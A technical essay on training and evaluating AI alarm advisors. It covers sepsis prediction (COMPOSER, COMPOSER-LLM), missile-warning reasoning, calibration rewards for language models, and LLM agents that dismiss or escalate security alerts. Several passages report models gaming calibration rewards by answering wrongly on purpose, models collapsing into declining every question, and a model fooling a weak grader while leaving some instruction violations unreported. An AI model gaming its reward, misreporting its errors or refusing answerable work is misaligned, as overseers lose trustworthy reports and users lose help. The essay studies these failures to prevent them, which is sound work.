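Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it, and reported a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths.

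Observed mortality fell by less, from 10.3% to 9.5%, or 0.8 percentage points. The researchers used a statistical model of earlier trends, the season and the patients' characteristics to predict what mortality would have been without COMPOSER, and the result was a rise to 11.4%. The 17% is the relative difference between 11.4% and 9.5%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from a predicted increase that did not occur. The 95% interval for the estimated reduction runs from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

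Both departments started using the system, so there was no comparison group from the same months. The staff had also received training on the new alerts, and the extra attention to sepsis may have helped by itself. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study did not examine patients without sepsis, so it cannot show whether false alarms led to unnecessary antibiotics. It also did not test COMPOSER without the "indeterminate" label, so it provides no evidence that the label prevented deaths.

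The nurses' behaviour is more encouraging. They received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and closed only 5.9% without giving a response. For more than half, they chose the option to notify a doctor immediately. Their responses stayed consistent for five months, as one would expect if fewer alarms reduce alert fatigue, but five months is a short test.

Evidence for sepsis prediction in general has similar gaps. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies and found that most were retrospective and few reported calibration. It rated the original COMPOSER study as having a moderate risk of bias. A randomised trial in San Diego, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested feedback to doctors about their care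 of septic patients and did not test the alarm.

### Comparing sepsis with its look-alikes

The system's successor, COMPOSER-LLM, considers rival explanations directly. It uses a language model to look for evidence in doctors' notes, which the original system did not read. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, divide COMPOSER's risk scores into three ranges. A score above 0.75 triggers an alarm immediately, a score below 0.5 does not trigger one, and scores in between go through a further check:

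1. The system searches the patient's notes for the passages most relevant to each of about 50 signs, such as fever, chest pain or a positive influenza test.
2. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, reads the passages and answers whether the sign is present, with a short justification. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
3. A separate program uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely the patient is to have each of 19 conditions. One is severe sepsis, and the others include heart failure, a blood clot in the lung, influenza and heat stroke.
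4. The system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest conditions and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

The program in step 3 multiplies the probabilities of the signs as if they occurred independently within each disease. Since signs such as fever and inflammation often occur together, this can exaggerate the evidence, as counting one source twice would. The exaggeration is less harmful because the system uses the results only to rank the conditions, but it can still change their order.

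The researchers tested COMPOSER-LLM on past records from October to December 2023, then on live data from May and June 2024. They also tried a version that calculated only the likelihood of sepsis, without the look-alikes. In the table, sensitivity is the share of septic patients for whom the system raised a timely alarm:

| System | Test | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
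|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | Past records | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| With sepsis signs only | Past records | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 |
| With look-alikes | Past records | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| COMPOSER alone | Live data | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| With sepsis signs only | Live data | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
| With look-alikes | Live data | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

Comparing sepsis with other conditions apparently removed about three-quarters of the false alarms while missing hardly any additional patients. Only asking the language model whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse, with a sensitivity of 34.4% and a positive predictive value of 35.1% on past records.

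The true improvement is probably smaller, because the researchers counted correct and false alarms by different rules. For a septic patient, an alarm counted as correct if sepsis ranked among the top five conditions. For a patient without sepsis, an alarm counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. A patient with heart failure for whom sepsis ranked third could set off an alarm that did not count as false. The version without look-alikes had no such ranking, so the difference in rules favours the full system.

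The sensitivity may also be overestimated, because the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once, which leaves out septic patients who never scored that high. The study's figures are also per hospital visit, while the 2021 table's are per hour, and this can make a large difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that another sepsis model had a positive predictive value of 14.5% per patient but only 4% per prediction.

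Staff did not see the system's alarms during the live test, so the test shows that the system could work with unfinished notes, but not how people would respond. Some of the false alarms might have been useful. Two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, though none of the 31 met the definition of sepsis.

The most confident alarms, with scores above 0.75, skip the check. That is reasonable in an emergency department, where delay is dangerous and the developers found that false alarms cluster at lower scores. It would be unsafe in an advisor for rare disasters, because an artifact can produce a very high score, as one did in the satellite system in 1983. A disaster advisor should check its most confident alarms too, but deliver them before the check finishes if there is no time to wait.

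### When a real disaster looks implausible

The main objection to these checks is that they favour familiar scenarios. Many real disasters have no precedent, and an enemy who knows which attacks the advisor flags as implausible can choose one of them.

An enemy can defeat the argument from five missiles. The 1% chance that an attack would look like that was a guess about the enemy's intentions, and a clever enemy might make it 100%. Even then, the odds of an attack would be only 1 to 30, because the artifact is still a hundred times more common than an attack. The chance of an attack would rise from 0.03% to about 3%.

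That increase matters because, under the illustrative losses used earlier for the three actions, silence is best when the probability is below about 0.05%, while 3% calls for a flagged alarm. An advisor should therefore repeat its calculation with the likelihood most favourable to the enemy. If the recommended action changes, the advisor's confidence depends on a guess about someone else's plans, and it should not stay silent on that basis.

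An enemy has less control over physical evidence. A government can decide to launch five missiles, but it can't easily make them invisible to radar, and a real attack would not show different numbers of missiles on displays that share the same data. Doubts based on physics or signs of faulty equipment therefore deserve more weight than doubts about motive. These doubts can still be wrong, since an enemy may interfere with the sensors.

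An attack and an artifact can also occur together if an enemy interferes with the warning system. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the false data well in June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. In the pot example, Gunn and colleagues note that if 80% of the altered pots were British, a long run of positive results would point to an 80% chance that the pot was British, instead of 50%. Likewise, if an enemy would probably jam or hack the warning system before attacking, an unexplained fault is evidence of an attack.

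If the advisor finds a fault that explains the alarm, its estimate of the chance of an attack should return roughly to the base rate, or higher if faults often precede attacks. The estimate should not fall below the base rate, because readings from a faulty sensor can't show that no attack is happening. The advisor should also report that it has lost a source of information.

The test for unfamiliar input is the weak point when a disaster has no precedent. Sepsis is common, so COMPOSER's developers had thousands of cases to store, and the system set aside septic hours less often than others. A new kind of disaster would resemble none of the stored cases. If an advisor labeled 20% of ordinary reports unfamiliar but 80% of reports of a new disaster, the label would be evidence for the disaster by 4 to 1. The label should prompt someone to examine the input, and the advisor should call the alarm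 implausible only if it finds signs of a fault, such as missing values or conflicting copies of a message.

An advisor may also be wrong in its whole line of reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and S means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S)

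In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Such flaws are not rare. They cite hospital studies suggesting that staff make dose errors in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though a mistake can kill.

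In the missile example, the odds of an attack after the radar saw nothing were 1 to 60,000. If there is a 1% chance that the advisor's reasoning is seriously flawed, and a 1% chance of an attack if it is, the overall probability of an attack is about 1 in 8,600. The second 1% is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. But an advisor that reports a chance of 1 in 60,000 implicitly assumes that both figures are much smaller. The same reasoning applies to an advisor that is 99.999% certain of an attack.

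A flaw in one argument is less dangerous when other, independent arguments support the same conclusion, because all of them would have to fail at once. A decision to dismiss an alarm is safer when it rests on radar that detects nothing, a known fault and an unlikely scenario than when it rests on the scenario alone, as long as the three reasons don't share an assumption.

American practice for shorter-range missiles offers one way to handle the remaining uncertainty. According to Hayes, commanders whose forces might have only minutes to take cover accept more false reports to get warnings sooner. The warning centre gives them a worst-case account of the event and identifies any information it knows to be false. Because commanders receive the warning along with the reasons to doubt it, an enemy cannot block the warning by making an attack look implausible.

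## Training a language model to doubt its own alarm

Developers may want a language model itself to judge how plausible its alarm is, because it can interpret evidence such as an engineer's note that a sensor behaved oddly last night. Ordinary code can't do that, although it can do most of the calculations described so far. There appears to be no published method for training a model to judge its own alarms. Researchers have trained language models to state their confidence, to decline questions they would probably get wrong, and to admit when they have broken instructions. Most of these experiments use trivia or mathematics questions, which models often answer correctly, so the methods need some changes before they suit alarms about rare disasters.

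The simplest option is to explain the stakes in the prompt instead of training the model. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models that a correct answer was worth 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only if the model was more than 70% sure. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed some principles of honesty. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the time instead of nearly always, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. But keeping the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better, with 32% wrong. On the other two models the full prompt did better than this cutoff, so a trained advisor should at least beat both methods.

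### A warning model that argues both sides

The closest existing work is a hospital warning model. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) first asked gpt-oss-120b which of 3,228 patients would die in hospital. When the model answered directly, its confidence ranged from about 50% to 100%. When it reasoned first, its confidence never fell below 99.98%. Its reasoning usually ended in a verdict, such as "this patient is likely to die", and its answer then repeated that verdict. An advisor that reasons before raising an alarm could become overconfident in the same way.

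Jang's team trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to write the evidence for each outcome separately and then answer immediately, with no verdict in between. The risk score is the probability the model assigns to the answer "yes". The model first learned to imitate arguments written by a stronger model. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it made several attempts at each case, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Attempts scored well if they gave patients who died or developed sepsis a higher risk than patients who did not. A separate term in the training objective trained the final probability on the actual outcomes.

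Across five datasets, the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.180 after the first stage to 0.038 after the second. Arguing both sides also mattered. On one dataset, a model that learned only the arguments for the correct outcome was worse at picking out the patients who died than one that learned no arguments.

An alarm advisor could likewise argue for a real event and for an artifact, then give a probability. But the hospital model's training included no cases that differed only in whether the equipment was faulty or how common the disease was, so it had little opportunity to learn how much either should change its answer.

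### Matched cases

A model trained on a log of past alarms might learn little more than that most alarms are false. Learning when to doubt an alarm requires groups of cases in which the signal is identical and only the context changes.

Suppose a disease-surveillance system reports a cluster of pneumonia, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 100. Developers can place the same report in different contexts and calculate the right answer for each. In this example, an incoherent detail, such as patients falling ill before they were exposed, cuts the likelihood ratio to 10. A fault that would have produced the report whether or not the cluster was real, such as duplicated records, cuts it to 1.

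| Base rate | Input | Scenario | Chance that the outbreak is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | No fault | Coherent | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | No fault | Incoherent | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Fault | Either | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | No fault | Coherent | 84% |
| 1 in 20 | No fault | Incoherent | 34% |
| 1 in 20 | Fault | Either | 5% |

The same report appears in every row, so the model gains nothing by memorising it. The developers decide at random whether each outbreak is real, using the probability in the table. In the fifth row, 34 of every 100 incoherent reports describe a real outbreak, so the model cannot learn that an odd detail means a false alarm. Some cases should also mention a fault in equipment unrelated to the report, because otherwise the model may learn to dismiss any alarm that comes with the word "fault".

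The answers to invented cases are only as good as the developers' assumptions. If developers assume that incoherent details are ten times as common in false reports as in true ones, when they are only twice as common, the model will learn to doubt too much. Developers therefore need to check these likelihood ratios against real alarms, including any from real emergencies.

### Imitating written examples

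The simplest way to use these cases is supervised training. For each case, the developers write a short argument for and against the alarm, followed by the probability from the table. The model then learns to reproduce this text.

This can damage the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues trained six models to predict whether they could solve a problem before trying it. Models that learned from bare labels ("solve" or "delegate") kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. They kept 83% to 90% when the labels came with written reasons, and all of it when they were trained with reinforcement learning. Gentler kinds of supervised training also preserved most of the ability, but the models' predictions were less accurate than after reinforcement learning. An advisor trained to output only "0.1%" might similarly become worse at reading the reports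 it is supposed to judge.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train accuracy and calibration together:

1. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. It discusses how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence q between 0 and 1.
3. A program checks the answer and sets c to 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong.
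4. The model earns c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, for which lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model gives p as its confidence. That maximum is p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

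The main experiment used questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Damani's team removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which trained the model to detect missing evidence, much as matched cases would. Qwen2.5-7B then had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained on correctness alone, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness and 0.40 for the original model. The improvement carried over to new material, but the error was seven times as large as in the main experiment. This training would probably help least with unfamiliar kinds of disaster, where an advisor's probability matters most.

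If the Brier term counts too much relative to correctness, the model can do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly. An honest attempt, reported with 30% confidence, earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing, so the model should try. If the Brier term counts double, the honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.42, or −0.12, and the deliberately wrong answer becomes the better choice.

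Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do exploit this. They trained three small models with various rewards. When the reward was the Brier score alone, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell to almost zero on all four datasets. When the reward was correctness plus a Brier term with double weight, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 21% to 10% for the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% for the easiest. When the two terms had equal weight, it kept nearly all its accuracy.

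An advisor that rates its own alarms has a similar loophole, since it could score well by raising absurd alarms and rating them at 0%. The developers can close it by fixing the question in advance, such as "Is there an outbreak in this district?", and requiring the model to give a probability for every case, whether or not it raises an alarm. The model then can't influence whether the correct answer is yes, so the Brier score is safe to use by itself.

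### Why dismissing everything scores so well

Rare events create a second problem, which fixing the question does not solve. Suppose 2% of alarms are real. A model that reports 0% for every alarm has an error of 1 on the real ones and 0 on the rest, so its average Brier score is 0.0200. The best constant answer is 2%, which scores

0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196

If a share p of alarms is real, always answering 0% scores p and the best constant answer scores p(1 − p). The difference is p², which is 0.0004 here and 0.000001 if 1 alarm in 1,000 is real.

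The consequences differ far more than the scores do. Under the illustrative losses used earlier to set thresholds, a 2% chance that an alarm is real justifies a check, while a 0% chance justifies staying silent. For 1,000 alarms, 20 of them real, the total loss is 15,000 units if all are checked and 200,000 if the advisor stays silent.

Real skill also improves the score very little. Suppose extra evidence lets the model put 18 of the 20 real alarms in a suspicious group, along with 98 of the 980 false ones. It should then report a 15.5% chance that an alarm in that group is real, and a 0.2% chance for the others. This would greatly help the person on duty, but the average score would improve only from 0.0196 to 0.0172.

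Noise in training can easily hide such small differences. If the model learns from batches of 32 alarms, 52% of the batches contain no real emergency, and in those batches a lower probability always scores better.

Some versions of reinforcement learning include a common setting that makes the model dismiss every alarm. Training usually compares each attempt's score with the average for the same case, and this setting divides the difference by the spread of the scores. Suppose there are 49 false alarms for each real one, and the attempts all report about a 2% chance that the alarm is real. Without the division, a slightly lower report scores a little better on a false alarm, while a slightly higher report gains 49 times as much on a real one. Because false alarms are 49 times as common, the two pressures balance at 2%, as they should. Dividing by the spread makes the pressure equally strong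 in every case, so the more frequent downward pressure wins and the reports drift towards zero. The same would happen for any event with less than a 50% chance. Tan and colleagues left this division out, and anyone training an alarm advisor this way should too.

Training with the logarithmic score can also help. Its penalty is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If 2% of alarms are real, reporting 0.1% instead of 2% makes the Brier score less than 2% worse but the logarithmic score 42% worse. Damani and colleagues avoided the logarithmic score because its penalties have no limit, which can reward wrong answers, but that objection doesn't apply when the question is fixed. Developers do need to set a minimum probability, because a report of 0% would bring an infinite penalty if the event happened. Tan and colleagues suggest a minimum of 1 in 203, which is too high for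 most disasters. Whole percentages have the same problem, because everything below 0.5% rounds to zero, but the model could state its answer as "1 in 5,000" instead.

When developers invent the cases, they know the right probability for each one, so they can also score the model against that probability, in log odds, instead of against a random outcome. Confusing 2% with 0.02% then counts as a large error every time. This removes the noise but ties the model even more closely to the developers' assumptions.

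### Three remedies and what they distort

Developers who train on actual outcomes have three main ways to make real emergencies count for more.

The most common remedy is oversampling, which means showing the model real events more often than they occur. If half the training alarms are real, always answering 0% scores 0.50, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so dismissing every alarm is no longer a good strategy. But the model also learns that half of all alarms are real, so it would report 90% for an alarm in the suspicious group when the right answer is 15.5%. The base-rate correction described earlier fixes this if the outputs are otherwise well calibrated, but it can't make up for a shortage of examples. If developers repeat the same 20 emergencies 49 times, the model may learn the details of those 20. Jang's team wrote several different sets of arguments for each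 rare case, which varies the text but does not add patients.

Cost weights multiply the error on real events, for example by 49. On average this has the same effect as oversampling, so the model again reports 90% for the suspicious group. That number combines a probability with a value judgement, and a reader can't separate them. The weights also have no effect if training divides by the spread of scores for each case, because a weight on the reward multiplies the score differences and the spread equally.

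A cleaner approach is to train the model's probability estimates without weighting errors, then account for the harm of each kind of error when making decisions. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model's decisions match the intended balance of harms. The method is to ask the model how likely a patient is to need emergency care, ask separately for a triage decision, and then calculate which ratio of harms best explains the decisions over many patients.

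The third remedy is to state the base rate in the prompt and vary it between cases. Suppose the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, and each case is an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 100. About 46% of the alarms are then real, so the model sees many emergencies, and they occur as often as the prompts imply. The model learns to combine the stated rate with the evidence.

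This makes the model dependent on whoever supplies the rate. The suspicious group shows how the three remedies compare:

| Training method | Model's report when the right answer is 15.5% |
|---|---|
| Oversampling until half the alarms are real | 90% |
| Weighting real events by 49 | 90% |
| Stating the base rate, correctly given as 2% | 15.5% |
| Stating the base rate, wrongly given as 20% | 69% |

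Stating the rate still seems best, because the person on duty can see the number and challenge it. Current models used stated rates almost perfectly in tests, but the rates tested went no lower than 1%, so developers need to check much rarer events separately.

### Rewarding the model for holding back

Another approach rewards the model's decision to answer or decline, rather than a stated probability. A typical scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. By Chow's rule, an ideal model would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ). For an alarm, answering would mean raising it without a flag, and declining would mean flagging it as implausible.

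*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can instead produce a model that declines every question. This can happen if answering every question would lose points on average. Early in training, the model becomes more likely to decline, and because it handles all questions in much the same way internally, it also declines ones it could answer. Developers normally add a penalty for straying from the original model, which should counteract this. But if a is the chance of answering, the effects of the reward and the penalty are both proportional to a(1 − a). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both effects weaken as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number to zero, which looks like progress.

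They confirmed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 factual questions that it usually got right. Within ten training steps, the model's median chance of answering fell from 100% to under 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The collapse did not occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in the training mix. A 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

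Che's team chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and other researchers have trained abstention without a collapse on easier mixes. Alarms are a much harder mix. If 2% are real and λ is 1, leaving every alarm unflagged earns −0.96 on average, while flagging every alarm earns 0. The model would have to earn 49 points for each real alarm it left unflagged for the two to break even. Even that might not be enough if training divides by the spread of scores, because the size of a reward or penalty then has no effect once the model flags nearly every alarm.

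They fix this by taking the decision out of training. The model must always answer and report its confidence, and a threshold outside the model determines what happens next. In a single run with the 7B model, this method gave answers to 98% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so whether confidence stated in words would work as well is still untested.

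Rewarding decisions also requires enough real emergencies in training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained tiny models on a puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. A model that almost never tries the hammer gets no reward for using it. If the original training games rarely showed the switch to the hammer, reinforcement learning made the model switch even less often. Learning to switch depended on how many groups of attempts included at least one success with the hammer. With about 35 such groups over the whole run, the model had an even chance of learning to switch, and with about 80 it had a 90% chance.

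Suppose an advisor initially stands by a real alarm only 1% of the time, and training uses 10,000 alarms with a group of eight attempts at each. If 2% of the alarms are real, about 15 groups will include a success, which is probably too few. If 20% are real, about 155 will. The figure of 35 is only a rough guide, because it comes from puzzle models and changes with their size and training settings. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also made a model for security alerts more dismissive, so the danger extends beyond puzzles. Training that requires the advisor to state a probability is less vulnerable, because even reports of 1% and 3% earn different scores.

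### A separate report after the alarm

A model may detect a weakness in its alarm but leave it out because a confident alarm receives a higher reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After the model answers, it is prompted to write a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A second model scores the report only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model does not lose reward by admitting a fault.

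OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not admit it in 4.4% of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, for example, it failed to report about 9% of its violations. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader. As the model learned to fool the grader, its answers became worse but its reports became more honest.

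An alarm advisor could use such a report to state whether it looked up the base rate, compared the processed message with the raw data and considered a harmless explanation. Developers can check many of these statements against its logs. The method is much weaker against honest mistakes. OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, it was nearly always because the model was confused or had not realised its error. A model that mistakes sunlight for a missile does not know it has an error to report, so the report can supplement a trained probability but not replace it.

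### A filter outside the model

Developers can also leave the advisor unchanged and train a separate filter to evaluate its output. The filter would take an alarm and its context as input, estimate the chance that the alarm is real, and flag it if that chance is low.

Damani and colleagues tried a full-sized second model as a filter. Its calibration error was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on new ones, only slightly worse than the 0.03 and 0.21 of the model trained to state its own confidence. Adding the second model roughly doubles the computing needed but leaves the main model unchanged.

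Filters also compare well with training a model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters only for accuracy on factual questions, then fitted a small classifier to each model's internal activity to predict which answers were wrong. They compared this filter with three methods that train the model to abstain, each time setting the filter to pass the same share of answers as the other method gave. The filtered answers had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than those of TruthRL, the best of the three methods, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of the others. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and the filter did slightly worse on the other two models.

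TruthRL did beat filters applied to models that lacked the accuracy training, but mainly because its answers were better. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined by a good filter. TruthRL's caution was also hard to adjust. Zhang's team retrained it with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. The right threshold for an advisor changes when a crisis begins or checking becomes slower, so officials need to be able to adjust it, which they can do in a moment with a filter.

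Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. Twelve reinforcement learning runs with different group sizes, thresholds and rewards gave no consistent gains. One reason may be that when the model answers on every attempt at a question, a penalty for answering lowers all the scores equally, so the model learns nothing from it. They also trained a filter on 8,000 of the model's answers and calibrated it on 500 further questions. On TriviaQA, the filter let through 31% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Filtering by the original model's own calibrated confidence let through 20%, of which 23% were wrong.

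The filter did not transfer well to a second set of questions, NQ-Open, for which Terven's team had not recalibrated it. It still beat the original model's confidence, but 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and declining every question would have scored better. An alarm filter will need recalibrating whenever a sensor, a data source or the kind of threat changes. Until it is recalibrated, a low score from the filter is a reason to check the alarm rather than dismiss it.

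## What happens when models dismiss security alerts

Computer security is the best available test of whether a model can recognise false alarms, because alerts are plentiful and someone can usually find out which were real. Detection software raises an alert when network activity matches a suspicious pattern. Analysts may face tens of thousands of alerts a day, most of them harmless. Language models already sort these alerts, dismissing some and escalating the rest to a person. Researchers can check these decisions against records of staged attacks or human analysts' verdicts. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) put the analyst's work at about an hour per alert in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*.

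Dismissing an alert is more drastic than adding a plausibility flag, since often nobody looks at a dismissed alert again. But both depend on the same judgement, and dismissing a real attack is like an advisor flagging a real emergency as implausible.

These models also judge another program's alarm, which may be easier than judging their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, it measured an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, roughly how often a model missed an error in its own output that it could correct in the user's message. An advisor may therefore doubt its own alarm less readily than the models in these security tests doubt a detector's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests reviewing a model's work in a fresh session, where it looks like someone else's,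 but does not measure whether this removes the blind spot.

An advisor's task is easier than full self-correction in one respect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into noticing an error, locating it and correcting it, and an advisor needs to do only the first two to flag its output as implausible.

### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test called ALERT-BENCH from four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. The model receives one alert at a time and has to search the logs before dismissing or escalating it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. Tsegai's team compared five common ways of organising the model's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

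| Method | How the model decides | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40% |
| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own decision | 51% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Takes a majority vote of three ReAct investigations | 54% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions that check its decision | 70% |

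Even the best method missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. It still classified about 93% of all alerts correctly, because most were harmless and it dismissed nearly all of those.

Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 missed attacks followed an investigation that found no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did.

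Searches that found nothing were almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. By the team's counts, investigations found nothing for about a fifth of the attack alerts and slightly under a fifth of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio of finding nothing was close to 1. The same was true when Soviet radars detected nothing in 1983.

More searching did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. Harder cases may produce more empty searches, so the empty results may not have caused the dismissals. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, they escalated similar numbers, with 79 for ReAct and 85 for Direct-Prompt. ReAct's main weakness seems to have been finding evidence rather than interpreting it.

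### Self-review made decisions worse

Self-Refine changed 95 decisions during review, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong decisions and made 132 right ones wrong.

The two methods erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine escalated 65 harmless alerts, up from 8, while Chain-of-Verification caught 67 attacks, down from 121. Asking a model to reconsider therefore does not reliably prevent false alarms or missed attacks.

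Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes by reinterpreting what it had already read, without finding any new records. *Cross-Context Review* cites a survey that similarly found that models prompted to criticise their own work rarely improve it unless the task is unusually suitable. An advisor should have a specific reason to revise its alarm, such as a reading from another sensor.

### A higher standard of evidence for dismissal

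Wrongly escalating an alert wastes some of an analyst's time, while wrongly dismissing one can let an attack continue. Dismissing an alert should therefore require stronger evidence, but four of the five methods found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct this. It divides the work among several roles:

1. An investigator searches the logs up to five times, then commits to a decision and cites its evidence.
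2. A challenger sees the decision and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and for missing evidence that could change the decision.
3. A judge makes the final decision or asks for another round of searching, up to a limit of three rounds.

Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of an attack, while dismissing one requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. If a search finds nothing, the question stays open unless that result establishes a harmless explanation.

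With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, only slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack. It used about as much computation as Chain-of-Verification, the worst of the five methods.

The challenger and judge probably did not cause the fall in missed attacks. All 31 times the judge overruled the investigator, it correctly dismissed a false alarm. It never requested a second round. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone missed four, the same number as the full system. Adding the other two roles cut false alarms from five to one, a difference small enough to be chance.

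The improvement in catching attacks seems to come from the investigator's better searches. AIDA had at least one empty search in only 10 of its 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the other methods. It also averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, which is consistent with a higher standard for dismissal.

The benchmark is also easier than it looks. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody would have known to use this filter beforehand, but Tsegai's team did adjust AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. In a second recording, with the instructions unchanged, AIDA caught 19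 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two of 317 harmless ones. This is encouraging, although 20 attack alerts is a small sample.

AIDA's success also depends on the model. The small Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, but GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of attack alerts and Llama 3.1 8B missed 91%.

Another way to raise the standard for dismissal is to escalate an alert if any one of several checks flags it. Between them, the five original methods escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so this rule would have cut the misses to 12%, but it would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to combine specialised checks. It also gives a reason for each dismissal, such as a data error or a flawed detection rule, much as a plausibility flag would. But one of the possible reasons is insufficient evidence, which would not justify dismissal under AIDA's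 standard.

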